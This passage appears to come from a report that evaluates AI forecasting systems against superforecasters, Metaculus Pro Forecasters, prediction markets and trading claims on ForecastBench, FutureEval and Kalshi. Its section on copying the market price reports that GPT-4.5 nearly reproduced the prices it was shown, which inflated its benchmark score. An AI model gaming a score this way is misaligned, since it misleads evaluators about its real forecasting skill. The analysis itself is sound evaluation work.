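Several of these studies claim that a small trained model matches or beats much larger ones. Lightning Rod Labs and its collaborators ran four tests for which they report Brier scores for both the small and the larger models. The last row includes the score for OpenAI's o3 from Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight-32B* page.

| Trained model | Test | Its score | Larger model | Market |
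|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 14B, ranked pairs | Backtest, 2,300 questions | 0.197 | GPT-4o, 0.196 | – |
| R1 14B, outcome rewards, seven forecasts combined | Backtest, 1,265 questions | 0.190 | o1, 0.202 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3-32B, generated questions | Backtest, 293 questions | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B, 0.211 | – |
| Foresight-32B | Live, 251 questions | 0.199 | o3, 0.205 | 0.170 |

The first test found no significant difference from GPT-4o, which was no longer OpenAI's strongest model. In the second, combining seven forecasts gave the small model an advantage unrelated to training. The version trained with the altered GRPO scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was not statistically significant. In the live test, Foresight-32B led o3 by 0.006. If the scores varied about as much from question to question as in the comparison with o1, the standard error on 251 questions would be around 0.01, so this lead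 could easily be luck.

The third test shows the largest lead, 0.032, but much of it may be due to calibration. Qwen3-235B had a calibration error of 0.19. Shifting each group of its forecasts to match how often the events happened would lower its Brier score by at least the square of that error, 0.036, to 0.175 or lower. The same correction would bring the trained model from 0.179 to 0.168 or lower. This correction uses the test's own outcomes, so it somewhat overstates how much recalibration would help either model. Even so, it suggests that simple recalibration, such as Platt scaling, could have given the larger model much of the improvement that training gave the smaller one. Training on outcomes does more than improve calibration, since OpenForecaster also gave more right answers.

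The results also depend on which models are used for comparison. Chandak and colleagues compared OpenForecaster only with models whose training data ended before May 2025, which made the backtest fair but excluded the newest systems. Han and colleagues compared their trained models with a more recent system, GPT-5.4 with web search, and theirs did better in some cases. That test ran for five days, with at most 50 next-day questions a day.

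The best support for the claim comes from Prophet Arena, a live benchmark run by researchers at the University of Chicago. Lightning Rod Labs reports that a later model, Foresight V3, ranked first on it, ahead of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The company claims that its successor, Foresight V4, is more accurate than every frontier model, but it tested this on Polymarket questions that it selected itself and that had already resolved. Every model received the same background material in both tests, so the tests measured how well a model turns given evidence into a probability. A frontier model that ran its own searches might have done better.

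## ForecastBench and the comparison with superforecasters

ForecastBench is a live benchmark that has tested both AI systems and superforecasters on events that had not yet happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, runs it and says that no other benchmark compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed this. Much of the dispute is about how to compare people and AI systems that never answered the same questions.

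### Questions from data series and from markets

A program generates a new set of questions every two weeks. Each set that Karger and colleagues released in 2024 had 1,000 questions, half of them about pairs of events. By October 2025, a set had 500 questions.

Half of the 500 are dataset questions, which the program writes by filling in a template from a data series, such as share prices, economic statistics or counts of violent events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025), in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give an example from September 2025 that asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the previous year. The other half are market questions from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars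 by 2030.

The program finishes each question set ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. AI developers get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so they can't easily answer them by hand.

The institute keeps two leaderboards. On the baseline leaderboard, ordinary models answer without search tools, extra training or market prices. On the tournament leaderboard, developers can use any method, and each market question comes with the market's price from the day the program created the question set. The comparison with superforecasters uses the tournament leaderboard.

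The human forecasts date from July 2024, when 500 members of the public and about 40 superforecasters answered a sample of 200 questions. They saw the market prices.

### Comparing scores from different questions

The superforecasters have not answered any of the newer questions, so their Brier scores cannot be compared directly with those of newer systems. The institute therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions, so that a forecaster who answered hard questions can be compared with one who answered easy ones. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.

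| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Market's Brier score on the same questions | 0.140 | 0.070 |
| Difference | −0.020 | +0.010 |
| Difference plus the average difficulty of all market questions (0.077) | 0.057 | 0.087 |

B has the better raw score, but A beat the market and B did not, so A ranks higher after the adjustment. The same adjustment applies to the superforecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved by August 2026. On these, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173.

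Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy, using AI models that took part in more than one round. Suppose an AI model scores 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.20 on the 2025 questions. If its ability has not changed, the 2025 questions were 0.05 harder. A newer model's score of 0.17 on the 2025 questions is then equivalent to 0.12 on the 2024 questions. If the superforecasters scored 0.13 in 2024, the newer model ranks above them even though it answered none of their questions.

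This method can overrate newer models, because an AI model's knowledge goes out of date, which can make later questions look harder than they are. Presumably for this reason, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once its knowledge cutoff is more than a year old.

The adjustment for market questions also assumes that a forecaster's lead over the market doesn't depend on how uncertain the market is. But Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market on questions priced near 50%, and worst on those priced near 0% or 100%. The average forecaster's result against the market differed by 0.035 between these two groups of questions, twice the superforecasters' lead. Among the strongest forecasters, however, the difference was only 0.013, and the superforecasters' questions were not an unusually favourable mixture. Correcting for the mixture changed the superforecasters'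 result against the market only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

In March 2026 the institute began to publish scores on a new scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

On the index, answering 50% every time scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%. At the time, the superforecasters' score of 0.086 converted to 70.6% and the best AI systems' 0.103 to 67.9%. Someone would score 70.6% by giving a probability of 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't, so the index is not the percentage of forecasts that were right.

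The new scale doesn't change the ranking, because a lower Brier score always gives a higher index. But the index is not a proper score, as Kučinskas and colleagues conceded after readers found the mistake in their post. On a single question it depends only on the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecaster who believes 70% gets the best average score by forecasting 100%. The incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears with ten independent questions, and the benchmark has hundreds.

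Index values from different dates are not comparable either. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, even though their forecasts and their difference from the market stayed the same. The institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions to everyone's score, and that average had risen by 37%. The rise affected every forecaster's score in the same direction, so it could not by itself have moved an AI system past the superforecasters.

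### Results from 2024 to August 2026

In the first round, the best models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well as the public's median forecast. Even with news articles and market prices, the models did clearly worse than the superforecasters.

By October 2025 many models had overtaken the public's median forecast, which had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.131 for GPT-4 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25. GPT-4.5's score was 60% below that 0.25, and the superforecasters' was 68% below it. These models had no access to news. Bastani and colleagues thought better-equipped systems would do better, and invited developers to enter them.

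Two such systems shared second place by January 2026, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One was an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that xAI simply gave the model each question with web search, search of posts on X and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts.

The other system, from the startup Cassi, has more steps. It breaks each question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves pages through a commercial search service, and discards those that are old or irrelevant. Several models then forecast the answer (o3 and GPT-5 in the January version), and another model uses their reasoning to produce a probability. On market questions, if this probability differs a lot from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and can change it. Cassi does not recalibrate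 the result, because it found that current models are already fairly well calibrated.

The market comparison improved Cassi's overall score by almost 0.01. Market questions count for half of that score, so the improvement on those questions was presumably almost 0.02.

AI systems first matched the superforecasters on dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and shows scores after about ten days. By mid-April, three of them had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* called the early result noise. That was a fair criticism of the result, but AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard by July.

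The Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, concerned the full tournament leaderboard. The best AI entry was a newer version of Cassi's system, with the same general design as in January but better research and data sources. Cassi's system and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system with a named developer had done before. On 10 August, its index on those questions was 76.6%, compared with 75.6% for the superforecasters.

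Other developers have since made similar claims. The startup FutureSearch says in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* that its agent also ranks ahead of the median superforecaster. Alur and colleagues had earlier claimed to match the superforecasters, but their result came from a backtest on the 2024 questions.

### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

The institute tested whether the differences between the AI systems and the superforecasters could be due to luck. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

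The lack of a significant difference does not show that the models and superforecasters are equally accurate, just as it did not for the twelve models and 925 people in 2024. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind support parity less than Cassi's does, because differences as large as theirs would be fairly unusual if they and the superforecasters were equally accurate.

Dominus's figures allow an estimate of the remaining uncertainty on market questions. Cassi beat the market price by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, so Cassi led by 0.0047. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.009, and the two sides answered different questions, so the standard error of the lead is about 0.012. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from Cassi being 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse. That range includes a deficit of 0.017, which the institute equated in January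 with about a year of AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute similarly warned in its announcement that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The announcement's headline, that AI had "likely reached parity", is a reasonable reading of Cassi's result but a stronger claim than the test itself supports.

### Copying the market price

On market questions, a model can get a good score by repeating the market price it is shown. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 nearly did this. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994. Half were within 0.5 percentage points of the price, and on 26 of 122 questions the forecast matched it exactly. This explains how GPT-4.5 could lead newer models on market questions, and makes that lead poor evidence of forecasting skill.

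The institute runs its own models both with and without the price. Dominus calculated that these models had an index of 51.5% without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1% with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9%, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts slightly less accurate on average.

In *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, Good Judgment complained that the institute had not said whether the top systems forecast independently or "[aggregate] market prices with extra steps". Cassi's January system had a step for using market prices, and the benefit of that step was several times Cassi's later lead over the superforecasters. But the superforecasters used prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

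Unless Cassi was lucky, it added something to the market's forecast rather than just copying it. The market price shown to forecasters was ten days old by the deadline, and a system with web access could have looked up the newer one. Submitting the newer price would have given an index of about 72.3%, below Cassi's 76.6%.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters did better than the market. In September 2025 they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was for a time below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast is little evidence that 100% was the right probability. The Fed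 makes about eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions.

### A test of 527 forecasters against the market

Dominus tested whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had beaten the market by more than luck could explain. The analysis covered 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Dominus randomly resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times and recalculated the entry's average difference from the market each time. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

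The correction is needed because, with enough forecasters, some will appear to beat the market by luck. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would seem significantly better in uncorrected tests. Those tests found two, Cassi (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.017).

The article says that these forecasters failed to beat the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days later. That later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 on 3,175 questions. If Cassi's questions were typical, its lead would be about 0.030 against the older price, instead of 0.022. In a simpler comparison, without a significance test, 69 of the 273 leaderboard entries had a better index than copying the older price would have given.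 The test therefore supports the narrower claim that no entry demonstrably beat the market price on the due date.

The correction was also very strict if only a few forecasters were good, and with only 2,000 resamples it could not have recognised a lone outstanding one. A single winner among 527 would need a p-value below 0.0001, but 2,000 resamples cannot produce one below 0.0005. At least six forecasters would have had to reach that minimum for any of them to pass. Dominus acknowledges this limit for one common correction but not for the one used for the headline result. More resamples would not have changed the result for Cassi, whose p-value of 0.004 was well above the minimum.

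Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values of Cassi and the superforecasters still deserve attention because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for having the best market score of any named AI system, and that score came from much of the same data. The superforecasters' smaller lead is therefore less likely to come from picking the luckiest entry, though it rests on only 57 questions.

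A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. The forecasting company Vaticinus Research (2026) measured this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* by predicting outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and a forecaster's probability together. The improvement in the logarithmic score measures how much information the forecaster added. Across 25 rounds and 370,972 forecasts, the average improvement for the institute's runs of leading models was about 0.001, with no increase between 2024 and 2026. For superforecasters it was about 0.09. This means that adding a superforecaster's probability raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 9% in relative terms, while adding a model's raised it by about 0.1%.

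The human figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions in one round, and the study has not been peer reviewed. Most of the models were also ordinary models with fixed prompts, unlike Cassi's system. Outside developers' systems that did their own research added slightly more, though Vaticinus Research considers that result fragile. The result would fit Alur and colleagues' earlier finding that combining their searching agents' forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone.

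### The 2024 human baseline

The AI systems on ForecastBench keep improving, but the superforecasters' forecasts are all from July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute scores those forecasts on what people could have known at the time, so their age alone does not make the comparison unfair. However, nobody can check the comparison on shared questions, and it depends on adjustments for question difficulty that the institute says become less reliable over time. Superforecasters may also have improved since 2024, for example by using language models themselves. AI developers can now design their systems around the templates for dataset questions, which the superforecasters were seeing for the first time.

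Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, hardly updated their forecasts, and had many questions and little time. Its own basic commissions use at least 16 superforecasters per question, about twice as many as answered the typical ForecastBench question, and let them discuss the evidence and update. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, teams forecast better than individuals. The AI systems could not revise their forecasts after the deadline either, so the lack of updating affected both sides. Still, the benchmark does not measure how well superforecasters can do under good conditions, so parity on it doesn't show that AI would match a well-run team.

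One reader of the forum version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought the comparison was unfair to AI because it set a single model against the median of several superforecasters, so only the humans benefited from averaging. This objection applied to GPT-4.5 but applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

The institute and Good Judgment also disagree about the choice of questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about new, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that many are effectively dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Long records give AI systems base rates to work from, though a question that a database can settle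 may still be hard to predict. About half of the market questions also had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left forecasters little room to show judgment.

Good Judgment prefers the evidence from Metaculus, where it says professionals have beaten AI "by a large margin". But *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 that lead was no longer statistically significant.

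The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. Their scores can be compared directly with those of AI systems if both answer the same questions. Good Judgment expects another one-time survey merely to "reset the clock", and proposes an open contest in which both sides keep updating their forecasts on questions from decision-makers. The institute also planned to revise the dataset questions and to ask for numerical ranges, since ForecastBench has so far had only yes/no questions. Conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash, may be harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts at the institute said AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at those.

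## Metaculus contests between bots and professional forecasters

ForecastBench compares new AI systems with superforecasters who answered different questions in 2024. Metaculus avoids this mismatch by having bots (programs that use language models to forecast automatically) answer the same questions as its Pro Forecasters at nearly the same time. The Pros have led in all six comparisons since 2024, but their last two leads were small enough to be due to chance.

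The contests are part of FutureEval, a benchmark that Metaculus (2026) launched in February. FutureEval also has a leaderboard of ordinary models that all use the same standard prompt, and it offers bot developers $175,000 a year in prizes.

### How the tournament works

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports the results of the spring 2026 tournament, which ran from 7 January to 15 April. The tournament had 297 scored questions and 173 bots, more than 60 of them run by Metaculus. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Metaculus sampled 99 of the questions at random, and ten Pros answered them.

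The Pros had three days for each question, and they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half, but that is plenty of time for a program, and it gave them news at least as recent as the Pros had. Neither side could see the other's forecasts, so the bots could not copy the Pros. Only the forecasts in place when a question closed counted, so the bots gained nothing from being able to update day and night.

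To form the bot team, Metaculus ranked the bots on the 198 scored questions that the Pros had not answered and took the top ten. Choosing them on the 99 shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions. Each team's forecast on a yes/no question was the median of its members' forecasts. For numerical questions, Metaculus averaged the members' probability distributions.

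### Peer and head-to-head scores

A peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question:

peer score = 100 × ln(*p* / *g*),

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and *g* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the others gave to it. A positive score is better than average, and all the scores on a question add up to zero. This largely removes the effect of a question's difficulty, but it makes a score depend on the competition, so 15 points against strong bots is a better result than 15 against weak ones. Peer scores normally cover the whole time a question is open. The bot tournament uses "spot" peer scores, which count only the forecast at closing.

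The head-to-head score applies the same idea to two teams. For an event that happens, it is

100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability).

Suppose the bots forecast 60% and the Pros forecast 75%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22.3. If it does not, the bots gave the actual outcome 40% and the Pros 25%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = +47.0. If the true chance was 75%, the bots' expected score is 0.75 × (−22.3) + 0.25 × 47.0, or about −5. The more accurate side therefore wins on average, but it can lose by a lot on a single question.

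### Six comparisons since 2024

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

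The last interval follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. A score of −1.25 means it was about 1% lower.

The bots seemed to fall further behind the Pros during the first year, although the intervals overlap so much that the true gap may not have changed. Metaculus suggested two reasons the gap might have grown. The 2024 tournaments had only yes/no questions, and bots did badly on the multiple-choice questions introduced in 2025. The Pros had also learned to work as a team. The bots were still getting better. One bot that Metaculus kept on GPT-4o, with small changes, fell from 4th of 55 in the first tournament to 82nd of 96 in the fourth as stronger bots entered.

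The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. An easier mix of questions doesn't explain it either. The 2025 tournament had more multiple-choice questions, but reweighting its results to match the spring mix changes the bots' score only from −20.0 to −18.7. The head-to-head scores also varied less than half as much from question to question in spring, which suggests that the two teams' forecasts had become much more alike. Metaculus has no Pro comparison for autumn 2025, so it is unclear whether the gap closed gradually or all at once.

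The interval for the spring result rules out a gap as large as any of the first four averages, which makes it better evidence of near-parity than a lack of significance alone. In a precision-weighted average of the two 2026 seasons, the bot team is about 1 point behind, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2.

In spring the Pros were ahead on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This could mean that the Pros were better forecasters who had some bad luck, or that they were overconfident, since overconfident forecasts also tend to win often by a little and lose occasionally by a lot.

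The bots did best on numerical questions, where they beat the Pros by 3.5 points. They trailed by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and by 5.0 on multiple choice, though there were only nine of the latter. Bots have an advantage on numerical questions that is unrelated to forecasting, because a program can submit a distribution with a spike at every whole number, while people must draw theirs on a screen. The spikes raise the score when the answer has to be a whole number. Metaculus converts questions with whole-number answers to a different format when it notices them.

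### Individual Pros and individual bots

Metaculus also ranked the Pros and the bots as individuals on the 99 shared questions. In mid-2025, all ten Pros had finished above every bot. In spring 2026, nine did, even though the two teams were nearly level. In summer, four did.

Combining forecasts probably explains most of the difference. The Pros could read each other's forecasts, so each had already absorbed much of what the team knew. The bots worked alone, so more of their errors could cancel out when their forecasts were combined. Suppose every Pro forecasts 80% after a discussion, while three bots forecast 65%, 80% and 92%. The bots' median is also 80%, so the two teams get the same score. But the bots' individual scores average 2.3 points below the Pros' if the event happens and 11.9 points below if it doesn't.

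The spring results fit this explanation. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually made the forecasts worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

The individual ranking also exaggerates the Pros' lead somewhat, because it adds up points instead of averaging them. Bots sometimes miss questions through technical failures and get no points for them. A bot from the startup Preseen averaged 23.2 points on the 71 questions it answered, a higher average than six of the ten Pros had, but finished fifteenth. The top bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5 points, just below the ninth-placed Pro's 20.6, and the interval around each average extended at least 6 points either way.

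### Experiments with Metaculus's own bots

Metaculus can test what makes a bot good because many of its own bots differ only in the model or the search service. Each bot searches for news, then follows a prompt of about 30 lines to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event could happen or fail to happen. It forecasts five times and submits a combination of the results.

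For the first year, the choice of model mattered most. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot of this kind running OpenAI's o3 came second of 96, ahead of nearly all the bots that outside developers had built. In spring 2026, the best of Metaculus's 65 bots used GPT-5.1, but its small lead over bots using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and o3 could have been due to chance.

More reasoning also helped in spring. Metaculus ran eight models at a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 peer points at its high setting and 4.6 at the standard one. If the setting made no difference, eight wins out of eight would happen by chance once in 256 times, though the pairs all answered the same questions and so were not fully independent. The 2025 results had been mixed, and o3 had done worse with more reasoning.

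Changing the search service made little difference. Eleven bots used the same DeepSeek model with different ways of searching, and the top two averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points, with intervals several points wide. A better prompt is also hard to find. In a review of its own research, Metaculus (2026) describes a prompt it had tuned until GPT-4.1's forecasts came close to the platform's crowd forecasts. In live use in autumn 2025, the tuned prompt averaged 2.8 points and the ordinary prompt 4.7.

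### What a scaffold adds

A scaffold is the program around a language model that runs searches, prompts the model, and averages its repeated forecasts. According to the developer of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, its scaffold runs several news and web searches in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question, and has a model read them.

In autumn 2025 the top five bots with scaffolds beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 peer points per question. All six used GPT-5, so the model does not explain the difference. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress, and the full range corresponds to roughly 6 to 12 months. But this comparison uses the most successful scaffolds rather than typical ones, and some of those five probably also had good luck. Astral Codex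 Ten informally estimates that specialised forecasters are about six months ahead of ordinary models.

Scaffolds probably matter more now because so many developers use good models. Of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey, 34 used a leading model. Metaculus's best bot had finished between first and sixth in each of the first four tournaments, but its best plain bot came 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 the following spring. Newer models may explain part of the spring decline, since other developers could upgrade during the season while Metaculus's bots stayed the same.

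In May 2026, the best model on the FutureEval leaderboard, which gives models no elaborate scaffold, was still about 16 peer points behind the Pros. Metaculus projected, using a straight-line trend, that such models would pass the Pros around June 2027. A team of the best scaffolded bots had nearly caught up with the Pros by May 2026.

### Surveys of developers

After each season, Metaculus asks developers how they built their bots and looks for features that correlate with high scores. These correlations are weaker evidence than the experiments because a developer who caps forecasts may also have a better model, more money or more time, and because Metaculus tests dozens of features at once.

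The strongest apparent lesson among prize winners in the autumn 2025 survey was to cap probabilities, for example by never forecasting above 97%. But in the spring survey, Metaculus found almost no relationship between capping and scores.

| Feature | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caps probabilities | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculates base rates explicitly | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
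| Uses more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |

The spring correlations cover about 40 bots, not only winners, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Still, the autumn findings on capping and base rates need much better support before anyone relies on them. Metaculus tested 33 features in spring. Four passed the usual test of significance, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation was +0.42, for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast.

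Capping makes sense under a logarithmic score. Suppose a cap lowers a bot's forecast from 99.9% to 97%. The bot scores 3 points less if it is right and 340 more if it is wrong, so the cap raises its average score if such forecasts fail more than about once in 115 times. Bots make such errors, for instance by mistaking an open question for one that has already resolved. A bot that rarely makes them would gain little from a cap.

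The evidence on combining forecasts also conflicts. In the autumn survey, 86% of winners combined forecasts, but in spring the practice was associated with slightly lower scores (−0.19). Metaculus's calculations with the actual forecasts are more informative here than the survey, and they show a gain from combining a few good bots. Similar evidence supports recalibration, since Platt scaling would have improved the bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions in early 2025 by 0.016.

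Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring, so money and staff have mattered less than one might expect. Simple mistakes can be expensive. Metaculus' *FutureEval* mentions a developer who lost about $500 in prize money because of one bug on a rare question format.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots and runs three times a year. Its questions resolve within about four months. In summer 2026 they included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of the MV Hondius. The best AI entry came eighth in summer 2025 and fourth that autumn. In spring 2026 Preseen came third, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen.

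AI systems came first, second and fifth in the cup that ended on 5 September 2026, with FutureSearch's entry in fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot was developed by Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Hindustan Times article comes from The Economist, and Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026) is a Croatian edition of it, so the two are not independent sources. The news agency AFP also reported, in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that AI systems took the top two places.

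Luck strongly affects a contest of about 50 to 60 questions, and the winner among hundreds of entrants is likely to be lucky as well as skilled. In the spring bot tournament, the two best bots' average scores over nearly 300 questions had intervals of roughly 4 to 5 points either way. If scores in the cup vary as much from question to question, the interval over 55 questions would be 9 to 11 points either way. The top ten bots in that tournament were all within 6 points of each other, so a single cup could not have ranked them reliably.

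The cup also rewards participation. Points go to forecasters who are close to the truth for longest, so it helps to answer every question early and keep updating. A bot can do this easily, but most people don't have the time. One of Metaculus's plain bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 cup, and also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat it was therefore in this smaller group, and it did worse than most of that group.

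The human entrants also vary in quality, and they shared only $5,000 in prizes in the September cup. Telling the Future calls such placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Good human entrants may also have used AI in their research.

Luck is a less likely explanation for three AI systems in the top five than for a single winner, particularly after a year of rising placings. Liang's bot was also leading a separate bot tournament at the time. The cup is good evidence that the best bots can now compete with the strongest regular entrants over a few months. The comparison with the Pros better tests whether bots match top forecasters, because it has more questions, a selected human team and a single scoring time. Neither contest tests forecasts of events years away, and Good Judgment objects that Metaculus's short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude.

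### Trading profits on Kalshi

Profits on a prediction market could be stronger evidence, because a trader has to beat others who also have money at stake. The Straits Times reports that Preseen co-founder Theo Summer used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio, which began at $100,000 in June, had grown 6% by September.

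Summer seems likely to have had a real advantage. His money grew about 55,000-fold, and if prices are fair, no betting strategy gives a trader chosen in advance more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. But people heard about his account because it did so well, and if a million traders without any skill had each gambled as boldly as possible, about 18 would have matched it. Few traders risk everything again and again, so luck alone would probably produce fewer such results.

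That advantage need not have been large. A trader who repeatedly found contracts priced at 50 cents that were really worth 55, and staked a tenth of the account on each, would typically need about 2,200 independent bets to make that profit, or ten a day for seven months. An automated system could plausibly find that many, though it would struggle to place the largest bets without moving the price. The profit could also have come from reacting to news faster than other traders or reading a contract's rules more carefully, neither of which would make the system better at forecasting events months away.

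The reports also don't cite an audit or a full list of trades, which would show how many bets there were, whether other accounts lost money, and how much the AI decided. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) relays what appears to be the same story from one founder, and another founder's claim that his firm was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed both but noted that the second result could be luck. The founders sell forecasts, so they benefit from such stories. FutureSearch's 6% gain is less subject to selection because the company is one of a handful of well-known startups, but $6,000 over a few months could easily come from a few lucky bets.

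Even an honest and complete trading record would be an imperfect measure of forecasting, because two systems with identical forecasts could end with very different profits. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on Polymarket during the football World Cup. It reports that 68% of the agents would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets according to their own probabilities. In 24% of bets, an agent went against the outcome its own reasoning favoured most. Preseen did not make the top five in the September cup, despite its founder's $1.9 million.

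## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasters have also made predictions about AI itself, and some can now be checked because their target dates have passed. Most of these predictions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. Some forecasters fitted trends to past scores, and others relied on judgment. Both kinds of forecast have been too low more often than too high.

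### From release date to benchmark score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict, about ten months ahead, how well AI agents would do in January 2026. An agent here is a language model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps. Companies no longer publish how much computing power they use to train most leading models, so the researchers started from each model's release date, since later models tend to have had more computing power and better training methods.

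Their method has two steps. The first is a straight line that predicts general ability from the release date:

*z* = *cx* + *d*,

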